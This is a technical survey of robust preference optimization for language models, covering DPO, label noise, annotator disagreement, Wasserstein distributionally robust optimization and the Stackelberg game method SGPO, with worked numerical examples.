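# Stackelberg and Distributionally Robust Preference Optimization for Language Models

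## Preference training, label noise and distribution shift

Preference optimization is a stage in training large language models that comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good example answers. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes responses like the better one more likely. Robust preference optimization methods handle comparisons that contain errors or come from people unlike the model's eventual users. They train the model against an adversary, a mathematical opponent that can alter the preference data within a fixed limit, so that the model still does tolerably well on the altered data. Some researchers write the problem as distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a technique from operations research and statistics. Others write it as a Stackelberg game, which economists use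 to describe a leader who moves first and a follower who reacts.

Most of these methods modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, still call it a standard objective for training on a fixed set of comparisons.

### From a comparison to a loss

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt x with two responses, the winner y_w and the loser y_l. Learning from such pairs requires an assumption about how the marks come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y1 to y2 is

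P(y1 beats y2) = e^r(x, y1) / (e^r(x, y1) + e^r(x, y2)) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards counts. A response that scores one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Some inconsistency between marks is therefore part of the model from the start. But the model ties the frequency of "wrong" marks to how close the two rewards are, and it assumes one reward function for everybody. Both assumptions come under strain below.

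The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the marks. It then trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Without this penalty, the policy could drift to strange responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

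This maximisation has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy shifts the reference policy towards responses with high rewards. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. Computing these probabilities requires Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a real language model.

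Rafailov and colleagues avoid Z(x) by turning the formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. So the policy itself can stand in for the reward model, and one can fit it to the marks directly, as an ordinary classification problem. The quantity that remains is the margin, the policy's implicit reward for the winner minus that for the loser:

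ξ = β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))].

The DPO loss of a pair is the logistic loss −log σ(ξ) = log(1 + e^(−ξ)).

If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −40 to −36 and lowered that of the rejected response from −45 to −51, the margin is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1 and the loss is log(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.31. Before training, when the policy equals the reference policy, every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2 = 0.69. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the margin after training would be −1 and the loss 1.31.

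The slope of the loss at margin ξ has magnitude σ(−ξ), which is 0.27 in the example and 0.73 for the same pair with the label reversed. A label that contradicts the current policy therefore pulls on it almost three times as hard here as one that agrees. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting essential because a simpler objective without it can make the model degenerate. The stronger pull is desirable when the contradicting label is correct, but it is just as strong when the label is an annotator's mistake.

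*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that when a share p of many annotators would choose the winner, the loss is lowest at the margin log(p / (1 − p)). Label noise also changes this share, and with it the best margin. If p is 0.9 and 20% of labels are reversed at random, the share becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Random reversals at a rate below one half weaken a preference but do not reverse it. Most pairs, however, have only one label, so the observed share is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without bound. If that label is wrong, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in favor of the wrong response.

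### Wrong marks and different people

A preference dataset consists of prompts, a model's responses to them, and labels recording which responses annotators preferred. Label noise means that some labels wrongly or inconsistently record the preferences the model is meant to learn. The share of flipped labels is written η. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the conditions of use, and it can occur even when every label is correct. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training population that mostly favours one completion and a later population that favours the other. Rechecking the original labels would not help in that case, because they were correct.

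The literature often conflates label noise with distribution shift. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, aim to test how methods handle shifts in preferences between training and evaluation, and they create the shift by reversing a share of the preferences in the training data, the same arithmetic that turned 0.9 into 0.74 above. This is label noise, because the reversed labels misstate the preferences of the same population used for evaluation. Training should give a high-loss pair less weight if it is mislabelled, but more weight if it comes from a group that the data underrepresent. An algorithm that uses only the loss cannot distinguish the two cases.

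Estimates of how common wrong preference labels are vary a great deal with the method. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags probable label errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. The flags are automatic and were not checked by human re-annotation. Pan and colleagues also treat each response as a separate item with its own score, so a good response that lost to a better one may well look like an error. The two high figures are best taken as signs of a problem, not as measured error rates.

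An experiment in *RLTHF* (2025) also supports the suspicion about HH-RLHF. It flipped the preference labels that a model disagreed with, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a summarization dataset, and then ran DPO on both the original and the altered data. On both datasets, the policy trained on the altered data beat the starting model more often than the policy trained on the original data did. Flipping a quarter of the labels in a clean dataset should hurt training, so many of the original labels it flipped were probably wrong, although more uniform labels are also easier to learn.

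The most direct test of label noise is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat judgments on responses to their own earlier queries, without seeing their first judgments. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. If each person had a fixed preference and each label were wrong independently with the same probability, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is far too small for this to be more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

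Random flips are also too optimistic a model of human error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the same person rated near-identical items on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of cases in one dataset and 35.7% in another. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. These percentages do not carry over to DPO data, because they come from ratings of single items and not marks on pairs. More usefully, the paper finds that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and this kind of error does not average out. Cho and colleagues add that some pairs have no right answer because both responses are equally good or equally bad, and they treat these ties separately from reversed marks.

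Disagreement between people differs from one person's inconsistency. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as variation caused by inattention, unclear instructions and other mistakes, and counts disagreement from personal beliefs and experience as signal. By that standard, much of the disagreement in preference data is signal. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to identify the reasons, allowing several per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%.

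Preference labels also depend on who provides them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate verdict. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' labels produced the same ranking of six models, but DPO trains on the label for each pair, not on averages over the dataset. Jha conjectures that reward-model training, which also uses labels pair by pair, inherits the difference between the groups, but did not test this.

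The evidence for shift between populations is larger and cleaner. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversations of their own choosing. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 54. A developer who trained a model on young annotators' preferences would misjudge what older users like, even if every label were correct.

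Distribution shift can also come from the candidate responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone in grief. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English responses of 21 language models clustered around secular and self-expressive values, and their value scores matched those of only 41% of the participants. In 60% to 80% of cases, the four candidate responses a model wrote to a prompt included no traditional response, or none that stressed security. A dataset of such candidates has few pairs in which an annotator could choose those kinds of response, however representative the annotators are.

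### A learner against an adversary

DRO replaces the average loss on the training data by the worst average loss over a whole set of possible data distributions. Xu and colleagues state the objective for DPO as

min over θ of max over P in U of E_P[loss of the policy with parameters θ].

The ambiguity set U is usually a ball around the training data, and its radius limits how far the adversary can move the distribution from that data. The worst-case distribution is the member of U on which the current policy has the highest loss. With a radius of zero, the objective is ordinary DPO. With a very large radius, the policy is optimized for data unrelated to the training set.

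Suppose 80% of the preference pairs are easy and 20% are hard, and a developer must choose between two policies. Policy A has a loss of 0.2 on easy pairs and 1.0 on hard ones. Policy B has a loss of 0.4 on both. On the training data, A averages 0.36 and B averages 0.40, so ordinary training selects A. If an adversary can raise the share of hard pairs to 30%, A's average becomes 0.44 and B's stays at 0.40, so the robust objective selects B. If the data never change, B's average loss is 0.04 higher than A's.

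Kim and colleagues point out that this objective resembles a zero-sum Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets where one firm commits to its output and a rival then responds. In preference training, the learner is the leader and must commit to a policy with the adversary's response in mind. The adversary is the follower and picks the distribution on which that policy does worst. Methods differ mostly in what the follower may change. In Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), it redistributes the margins. Kim and colleagues let it change only the labels, because they think an adversary with power over the whole dataset can also put more weight on prompts no user would write, which makes the policy needlessly cautious.

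Worst-case loss can be a poor measure of a policy because some data is hard for every policy. Regret corrects for this by measuring how much worse a policy does on a given distribution than the best policy for that distribution. If A and B are the only candidates, B has a regret of 0.04 on the training data, where A is best, and A has a regret of 0.04 when 30% of the pairs are hard. Their largest regrets are equal, but their worst-case losses are 0.44 and 0.40. A guarantee about worst-case loss therefore doesn't carry over to regret, or vice versa.

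### Measuring how far the data may move

The ambiguity set needs a measure of distance between distributions, and this measure determines which changes the adversary can make. For example, an adversary might change a dataset's shares of pairs with margins 0 and 2 from one half each to one quarter and three quarters.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here ½ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. It is the share of probability mass that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves.

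The KL divergence of the altered distribution Q from the original P is the sum of Q log(Q/P) over all points, here 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) = 0.13. It is not symmetric, so the order of Q and P matters. KL divergence has two unrelated uses in this field. The KL term in RLHF keeps the policy's responses near those of the reference policy, whereas a KL ball limits how far an adversary may shift the data distribution.

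The Wasserstein distance W1 is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. For example, if a quarter of the mass travels from 0 to 2 and the rest stays in place, W1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

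If the adversary instead shifts every margin down by 0.1, W1 is only 0.1, but total variation is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite, because the two distributions no longer share a single point. An adversary with a KL budget can therefore only reweight pairs already in the data, and cannot introduce a response or a mark that the dataset lacks. A Wasserstein adversary can create new points near existing ones, and for some losses its effect reduces to a simple penalty. The designer chooses how to measure distance and must decide, for instance, how far a pair lies from the same pair with its mark reversed. Below, ε is the radius of a Wasserstein ball and ρ is the radius of any other ball.

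The adversary exists only inside the training objective. Where it can alter prompts, it alters only those in the training pairs. Robustness here concerns errors in the preference data and differences between those data and later users. It does not by itself protect against jailbreaks, in which someone writes a prompt to trick the finished model into a response it would normally refuse.

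## How a Wasserstein adversary becomes a penalty

The worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball often equals the average training loss plus a penalty. This holds if the loss is convex and has a bounded slope, as DPO's logistic loss does. A developer can then minimise that sum without simulating an adversary, which would otherwise mean searching infinitely many distributions for a worst one that changes whenever the policy does. Whether the penalty alters the trained policy depends on what the adversary moves.

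The mathematics comes from operations research. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) worked it out for problems such as choosing an investment portfolio from a short record of returns. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) proved the central result under much weaker assumptions.

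### The dual problem

Let z_1, …, z_N be the data points, let ‖z − z′‖ be the distance between two points, and let ℓ(z) be the loss of one fixed policy at z. The training distribution puts mass 1/N on each data point. The adversary's problem is to find

sup E_Q[ℓ(z)] over all distributions Q with W1(Q, training data) ≤ ε.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no such Q exceeds. It can differ from a maximum, because there may be no Q that reaches it.

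A distribution in the ball corresponds to a plan for moving the data. Each point z_i has mass 1/N, and the adversary spreads that mass over new points, keeping the average distance moved at most ε. We can replace this constraint with a penalty by letting the adversary move mass any distance, but subtracting λ times the average distance from the expected loss and adding the constant λε. Any plan that satisfies the original constraint has a penalty of at most λε, so its penalized objective is at least its expected loss. Maximizing the penalized objective therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every λ ≥ 0.

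Under a price, the data points no longer compete for a shared budget, and the adversary can treat each one separately. The best it can do with z_i is to send all its mass to wherever the loss minus the travel cost is highest. The upper bound becomes

λε + (1/N) Σ_i sup_z [ℓ(z) − λ‖z − z_i‖].

The dual problem is to choose the λ that minimizes this bound. If strong duality holds, the minimum equals the worst-case loss, so we can replace the search over infinitely many distributions with a search for one number, λ, and a separate search for each data point.

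Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved strong duality for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Gao and Kleywegt proved it for any starting distribution on any complete, separable space, provided the loss does not grow too fast and meets a mild continuity condition. Text strings under edit distance form such a space, so duality covers an adversary that rewrites responses word by word, although solving the dual problem then requires finding the worst rewrite of every response, which is hard. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, later gave a short proof for any transport cost and any measurable loss, provided the order of maximising and averaging can be exchanged.

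The result also covers total variation. If any two different data points are one unit apart, W1 equals total variation, the share of mass that moves. The adversary then moves a share ε of the mass from the pairs with the lowest loss to wherever the loss is highest.

### From steepness to a penalty

A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving a data point by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. The DPO loss log(1 + e^(−ξ)) is 1-Lipschitz in the margin ξ because the magnitude of its slope, σ(−ξ), is always below 1.

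When λ = L, moving z_i raises the loss by no more than λ times the transport cost, so the adversary gains nothing by moving it. Each bracket in the dual then equals ℓ(z_i), and the bound is the average loss plus Lε. A larger λ also leaves every point in place, so it only increases the term λε.

A lower price has a drastic effect if the loss is convex, L is its steepest slope and the data space has no boundary. Somewhere the loss climbs faster than λ, and a convex function keeps climbing at least that fast in the same direction forever. The adversary can then make an unlimited profit by sending mass further and further out, and the bound is infinite. The best price is therefore L, and

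worst-case loss = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(z_i) + Lε.

If two equally common kinds of preference pair have margins 0 and 2, their losses are 0.69 and 0.13, and the average loss is 0.41. If the adversary can move the margins anywhere on the real line with a budget of ε = 0.1, the worst-case average loss is 0.51.

Without convexity, or on a bounded space, Lε is only an upper bound on the adversary's gain. Suppose the loss is 0 for z below 0, rises with slope 1 up to z = 1, and then stays at 1. A data point at −1 must move a distance of 2 before its loss rises by 1, so the adversary gains only ε/2, although the steepest slope is 1 and the bound is therefore ε.

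### When the penalty changes the policy

The formula holds for one policy at a time, but training compares many policies, and the penalty affects the comparison only if L differs between them. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that if L is the same for every decision, the robust problem and the ordinary one have the same solutions at any radius. They suggest this could explain why plain averaging does surprisingly well on some problems.

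If the adversary can move margins freely, the penalty is the same for every policy. The logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz in the margin whichever policy produced it, so the robust objective is the DPO loss plus the constant ε, and the same policy minimizes both. A method that places its Wasserstein ball in the space of margins, as SGPO does, can therefore differ from DPO only if it restricts the adversary further.

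The outcome changes if the adversary moves the features of the responses. Researchers often analyse DPO with log-linear policies, and Xu and colleagues do so for their guarantees. In a log-linear policy,

π_θ(y | x) is proportional to e^(θ·ψ(x, y)),

where ψ(x, y) is a fixed vector of numbers describing the response and θ is the vector of parameters to learn. Suppose the reference policy has the same form, with parameters θ_ref. The normalising constants cancel, as Z(x) did earlier, and the margin is

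ξ = β (θ − θ_ref) · φ, with φ = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l).

The data point is now the feature difference φ. Moving φ by one unit changes the margin by at most β‖θ − θ_ref‖, so this is the steepest slope of the loss. If φ can lie anywhere, the worst-case loss is

average DPO loss + εβ‖θ − θ_ref‖.

The adversary becomes a penalty on the distance between the parameters and the reference policy. Xu and colleagues assume that every feature vector has length at most 1, so feature differences have length at most 2, and the formula is an upper bound.

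The shape of the penalty depends on how the designer measures distance between feature vectors. With straight-line distance, the penalty is the ordinary length of θ − θ_ref. If distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of θ and θ_ref, which tends to leave many parameters exactly at their reference values. Gao and Kleywegt showed that, in general, the penalty for linear losses uses the dual of the norm that measures distance between feature vectors.

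A policy with a single feature shows how the penalty moves the optimum. Let φ be +1 for 74% of the pairs and −1 for the rest, and write w for β(θ − θ_ref), the margin of a pair with φ = +1. The DPO optimum satisfies σ(w) = 0.74, so w = 1.05. This is the optimal margin found earlier for a 90% preference with 20% of the labels reversed at random. With the penalty ε|w|, the optimum satisfies σ(w) = 0.74 − ε as long as 0.74 − ε exceeds one half. At ε = 0.1 the margin is 0.58. For ε ≥ 0.24 it is zero, and the policy stays at the reference. The penalty therefore shrinks a margin that label noise had already made too small.

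The penalty is more useful when DPO alone would make the margin too large. If φ is +1 for every pair, DPO's best margin is infinite, but the penalty with ε = 0.05 moves the optimum to σ(w) = 0.95, a margin of 2.94.

The margin of a neural network is not a linear function of fixed features, so this formula does not carry over exactly. WDPO, Xu and colleagues' algorithm for full-size language models, uses an approximation.

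### A worst case that no distribution reaches

In the example with margins 0 and 2, the adversary has a budget of 0.1 and the worst-case loss is 0.1 above the average loss. If the adversary lowers every margin by 0.1, the average loss rises by only 0.032, because the logistic loss is fairly flat at those margins. It can raise the loss more by moving a small share of the mass much further. Moving 1% of the mass from margin 0 to −10 uses the whole budget and raises the loss by 0.093. Moving 0.1% of the mass from 0 to −100 uses the same budget and raises the loss by 0.099.

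Moving a share a of the mass by a distance of 0.1/a raises the loss by almost exactly 0.1 − 0.69a. The adversary always gains by moving less mass further, and the increase approaches 0.1. No distribution reaches 0.1 because the slope of the logistic loss is below 1 everywhere, so every move raises the loss by less than the distance travelled.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a similar example with a loss that is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly. Gao and Kleywegt state exactly when a worst-case distribution exists, using the optimal multiplier λ and the loss's growth rate, which is its increase per unit of distance very far from the data. A worst-case distribution exists if λ is higher than the growth rate. If the two are equal, it exists only if the adversary can use its whole budget on moves that increase the loss by exactly λ times the distance moved. For the logistic loss,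 both numbers are 1 at every radius, but every move increases the loss by less than the distance moved, so no worst-case distribution exists.

This doesn't affect an algorithm that minimises the average loss plus the penalty, but an algorithm that constructs the worst-case data and trains on it has a problem, because no such data exists. The usual remedy is to restrict the adversary to a bounded region. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show, for the class of losses they treat, that a worst-case distribution always exists if the data space is closed and bounded.

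Suppose that margins must stay between −10 and 10. The adversary now gets the most from its budget by moving 1% of the mass from margin 0 to −10, and the worst-case loss is 0.503 instead of 0.510. It doesn't move the pairs with margin 2, because they are farther from −10 and moving them raises the loss less per unit of distance. Gao and Kleywegt prove that when a worst-case distribution exists, there is always one in which each data point moves as a whole or stays put, except that at most one splits in two. With 200 pairs, two of those with margin 0 would move to −10. With 50 pairs, one would split, and half of its mass would move to −10.

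The restriction also makes the penalty depend on the policy again, because the gain now depends on where the lowest margins are. If the lowest margin were −2 instead of 0, the same budget would raise the loss by 0.098 instead of 0.093. The effect is small here and shrinks as the region grows.

### Balls of order 2

Penalizing squared distance also discourages very long moves. An order-2 ball contains the distributions the adversary can reach with a mean squared distance of at most ε². Strong duality holds as before, with λ‖z − z_i‖² in place of λ‖z − z_i‖ and λε² in place of λε. The penalty now grows faster with distance than the logistic loss can, so the adversary gains more from many small moves than from a few enormous ones, and a worst-case distribution exists without any limit on the margins.

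For small moves the loss is nearly a straight line. If the adversary shifts z_i by a small vector, the loss changes by roughly the slope at z_i times the length of the shift, provided that the shift points in the steepest direction. The best use of a budget for squared distance is to move each point in proportion to its slope. The worst-case loss is then approximately

average loss + ε · √(average squared slope at the data points).

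Researchers call this a gradient-norm penalty. It uses the slopes at the data points, whereas Lε uses L, the steepest slope anywhere. In the running example, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.12, and at ε = 0.1 the penalty is 0.036, compared with 0.1 for the order-1 ball.

The approximation requires a small radius ε. If the slope changes by at most H per unit of distance, the error is at most Hε²/2. For the logistic loss as a function of the margin, H is 1/4, so the error at ε = 0.1 is at most 0.00125. In the log-linear case, H is β²‖θ − θ_ref‖²/4, so a radius that is small enough near the reference policy may be too large once the parameters have moved far from it.

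The log-linear penalty becomes εβ‖θ − θ_ref‖ multiplied by the root mean square of σ(−ξ) over the training pairs. It still pulls the policy towards the reference, but less strongly, and the pull weakens as the policy fits the data better. In the single-feature example, ε = 0.1 moves the best margin from 1.05 to about 0.84, whereas the order-1 ball of the same radius moves it to 0.58.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022) covers both penalties in one theory, in which a Wasserstein adversary adds a penalty on how much the loss varies. The order of the ball must suit the loss. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, an order-1 adversary can move a share ε/r of the mass a distance r and raise the loss by εr. This grows without limit as r increases, so the worst-case loss is infinite at any positive radius ε.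 A preference loss that penalises the squared error of the margin would need a ball of order 2 or higher.

### Choosing the radius

The classical way to choose ε is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that the N data points are independent draws from a distribution whose tails fall off exponentially. For a radius of at most 1, the probability that the true distribution lies outside the ball is then at most

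c₁ · e^(−c₂ N ε^max(d, 2)),

where d is the dimension of the data and c₁ and c₂ do not depend on N (the case d = 2 needs a slightly different formula). One can fix an acceptable probability of failure and solve for ε. Whenever the true distribution is inside the ball, the worst-case loss of the trained policy is at least its true expected loss. The developer thus has a ceiling on the loss to expect from new data, without having seen any.

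A KL ball cannot give this guarantee when the data are continuous. It contains only reweightings of the training points, so it contains the true distribution with probability zero, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out.

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate a related weakness with the brightness values of a photograph. An observer has a low-contrast copy and wants a ball around it that includes the original. The KL divergence from the copy is 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for a version so dark that little is visible, so any KL ball that includes the original also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the original and 84.0 for the dark version, so the original is closer, as it should be.

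If the ball must cover the true distribution, the data needed to shrink its radius grows exponentially with the dimension d. Halving the radius at the same confidence takes four times as much data in one dimension, 1,024 times as much in ten, and an impossible amount for the feature vectors of a language model, which have thousands of dimensions. Applying the bound to the margins, which are one-dimensional, doesn't avoid this problem, because the margins change with the policy and the bound requires data whose distribution is fixed before training starts.

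*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes this dependence on dimension as fundamental, since no better rate is possible for covering the true distribution. It also notes that covering is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The worst-case loss only has to exceed the true loss of the policies under consideration, and a much smaller ball can often achieve that. For a single fixed policy, the average loss on a sample typically differs from the true loss by an amount proportional to 1/√N, whatever the dimension, and Lε only has to exceed this difference. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) extended the idea to whole classes of losses and gave what Gao believes to be the first finite-sample guarantee of this kind that avoids the dependence on dimension.

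Smaller radii also work better in experiments. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated a market with ten assets and chose portfolios from samples of different sizes, repeating each experiment 200 times. The portfolios performed better on new data as the radius grew to a critical value, and worse beyond it. At very large radii the method ignored the data and divided the money equally between the assets, much as the log-linear policy above stays at the reference. The best radius shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. At that rate, 100 times more data cuts the radius by 90%, compared with 37% under the covering bound in ten dimensions.

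They recommend using the data to choose the radius, by cross-validation or bootstrapping depending on the goal. Cross-validation tests each candidate radius on data held out from training and picks the one with the lowest loss. Bootstrapping repeats the training on random resamples and can pick the smallest radius at which the worst-case loss is a valid ceiling in, say, 90% of them. A radius chosen for the lowest loss may give a less reliable ceiling.

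All of these procedures assume that the training data come from the population of interest, so they protect only against sampling error. In preference training, the larger worry is that the labels are wrong or that future users will differ from the annotators. The ball must then also cover the distance between the training population and the population of interest, and that distance does not shrink as the dataset grows. Cross-validation cannot reveal it, because the held-out pairs come from the same annotators and contain the same kinds of errors.

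In the single-feature example, a ball large enough to contain the true preferences prevents the policy from learning anything from the labels, even though nine out of ten annotators agree on the better response. Reversing a label turns φ into −φ, which is a distance of 2 when φ is +1 or −1. To turn the observed 74% back into the true 90%, the adversary has to move 16% of the mass by 2, which requires a radius of at least 0.32. However, the penalty keeps the policy at the reference at any radius of 0.24 or more.

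## A leader-follower game over preference margins

Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO) treats preference training as a game between the policy and an adversary that alters its margins. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* for training with few human labels, where the model labels most preference pairs itself and gets some wrong. The policy moves first, as the leader. The adversary, as the follower, responds to the margins that this policy gives to the training pairs by replacing them with worse ones, within a W1 distance of ε.

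### The objective and the equilibrium

Let P̂_π be the distribution of the margins that policy π gives to the N training pairs, with mass 1/N on each. The game is

max over π of min over P with W1(P, P̂_π) ≤ ε of E_P[log σ(ξ)].

Since log σ(ξ) is the negative of the logistic loss, the follower maximizes the average loss within its budget, and the leader looks for the policy that minimizes this worst-case loss.

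In a Stackelberg equilibrium (π*, P*), P* is a best response to π*, meaning a distribution in the ball around P̂_π* that attains the minimum, and no other policy does better than π* when the follower gives its best response to each policy. Instead of the second condition, a Nash equilibrium requires π* to be the best policy against P* held fixed, so that neither player can gain by moving alone.

Chu and colleagues prove an existence theorem for this equilibrium and a convergence theorem for a procedure that alternates between the players. The follower computes a worst-case distribution P_t for the current policy π_t, and the leader then takes a proximal step, which in its standard form is

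π_{t+1} = argmax over π of E_{P_t}[log σ(ξ)] − ‖π − π_t‖² / (2τ).

The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a smaller τ means shorter steps.

In the February 2025 version of the paper, the ball contained distributions over pairs of responses. The later version switched to margins, which is more practical because the distance between two margins is a subtraction, whereas a ball over responses needs a distance between texts. This change also affects the game. An adversary that rewrites responses can exploit a policy whose log-probabilities react strongly to small edits, so the penalty depends on the policy, as it did for log-linear policies and feature vectors. An adversary that changes margins directly cannot exploit that sensitivity.

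The meaning of ε changes too. Reversing a label moves its margin from ξ to −ξ, a distance of 2|ξ|. If half the pairs have margin 2 and half have margin 0.5, a reversal moves the margin by 2.5 on average, so a radius of ε = 0.1 covers random reversals of only 4% of the labels. Covering 20% would take a radius of 0.5. As training widens the margins, a fixed radius covers a smaller share of wrong labels.

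### On an unbounded line the game is DPO

Lemma 3.1 of the paper gives the follower's value when margins can be any real number:

min over P of E_P[log σ(ξ)] = E_{P̂_π}[log σ(ξ)] − ε.

This is the Lipschitz penalty from the previous section with L = 1. The follower can raise the average loss by at most ε, and it can get arbitrarily close to that bound by moving less and less mass farther and farther.

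The exact game therefore has the same gradient as DPO for every ε and ranks all policies in the same order, so it has the same optimal policies. A developer could set ε to 0.001 or to 10 and train the same model. The argument uses only the margins, so it holds for neural networks as well as log-linear policies, and for any number of wrong labels.

The lemma usefully guarantees that a policy with an average loss of 0.30 has an average loss of at most 0.40 on any margin distribution within 0.1 of its own. This guarantee applies to DPO as much as to SGPO.

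### What a floor under the margins changes

The simplest way to make SGPO differ from DPO is to limit the follower to a bounded range of margins. For example, if ε = 0.1 and two equally common kinds of pair have margins 2 and 0.5, their losses are 0.1269 and 0.4741. The average loss is 0.3005 and the unrestricted worst case is 0.4005. If no margin may fall below −1, the loss on any pair is at most 1.3133.

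The logistic loss gets steeper as the margin falls, so when the follower moves mass, it should move it all the way to the floor. Moving mass from 0.5 to −1 raises the loss by 0.839 over a distance of 1.5, or 0.559 per unit. Moving it from 2 to −1 raises the loss by 1.186 over a distance of 3, or 0.395 per unit. The follower therefore starts with the lowest margin. With a budget of 0.1, it can move 0.1/1.5 = 6.7% of the total mass from 0.5 to −1, which raises the average loss by 0.056, to 0.3564.

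The same rule solves the problem for any number of pairs. The follower sorts the pairs by margin and moves them to the floor, starting with the lowest, until the budget runs out, splitting the last pair if necessary. It therefore first moves the pairs the policy fits worst. Some of these are hard or come from a minority of annotators, and others are mislabeled.

The increase in loss now depends on the policy, so the game no longer coincides with DPO. In the example, the increase equals ε times the average steepness of the loss between the floor and the lowest margin. Raising the lowest margin reduces this steepness, so the leader has an extra reason to raise that margin. When the leader accounts for the follower's reaction, the pull on the pairs with margin 0.5 is 0.201, 6% higher than the 0.189 under DPO. The pull on the pairs with margin 2 stays at 0.060.

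Even with a floor, a margin adversary also has little effect on the trained policy. In the earlier single-feature example, 74% of the pairs have margin w and the rest have margin −w, and DPO's best margin is 1.05. With ε = 0.1, the best margin is 1.01 with a floor at −3 and 1.03 with a floor at −10. An adversary that moved the features within the same radius lowered it to 0.58, though this comparison is only rough because the two radii measure different things.

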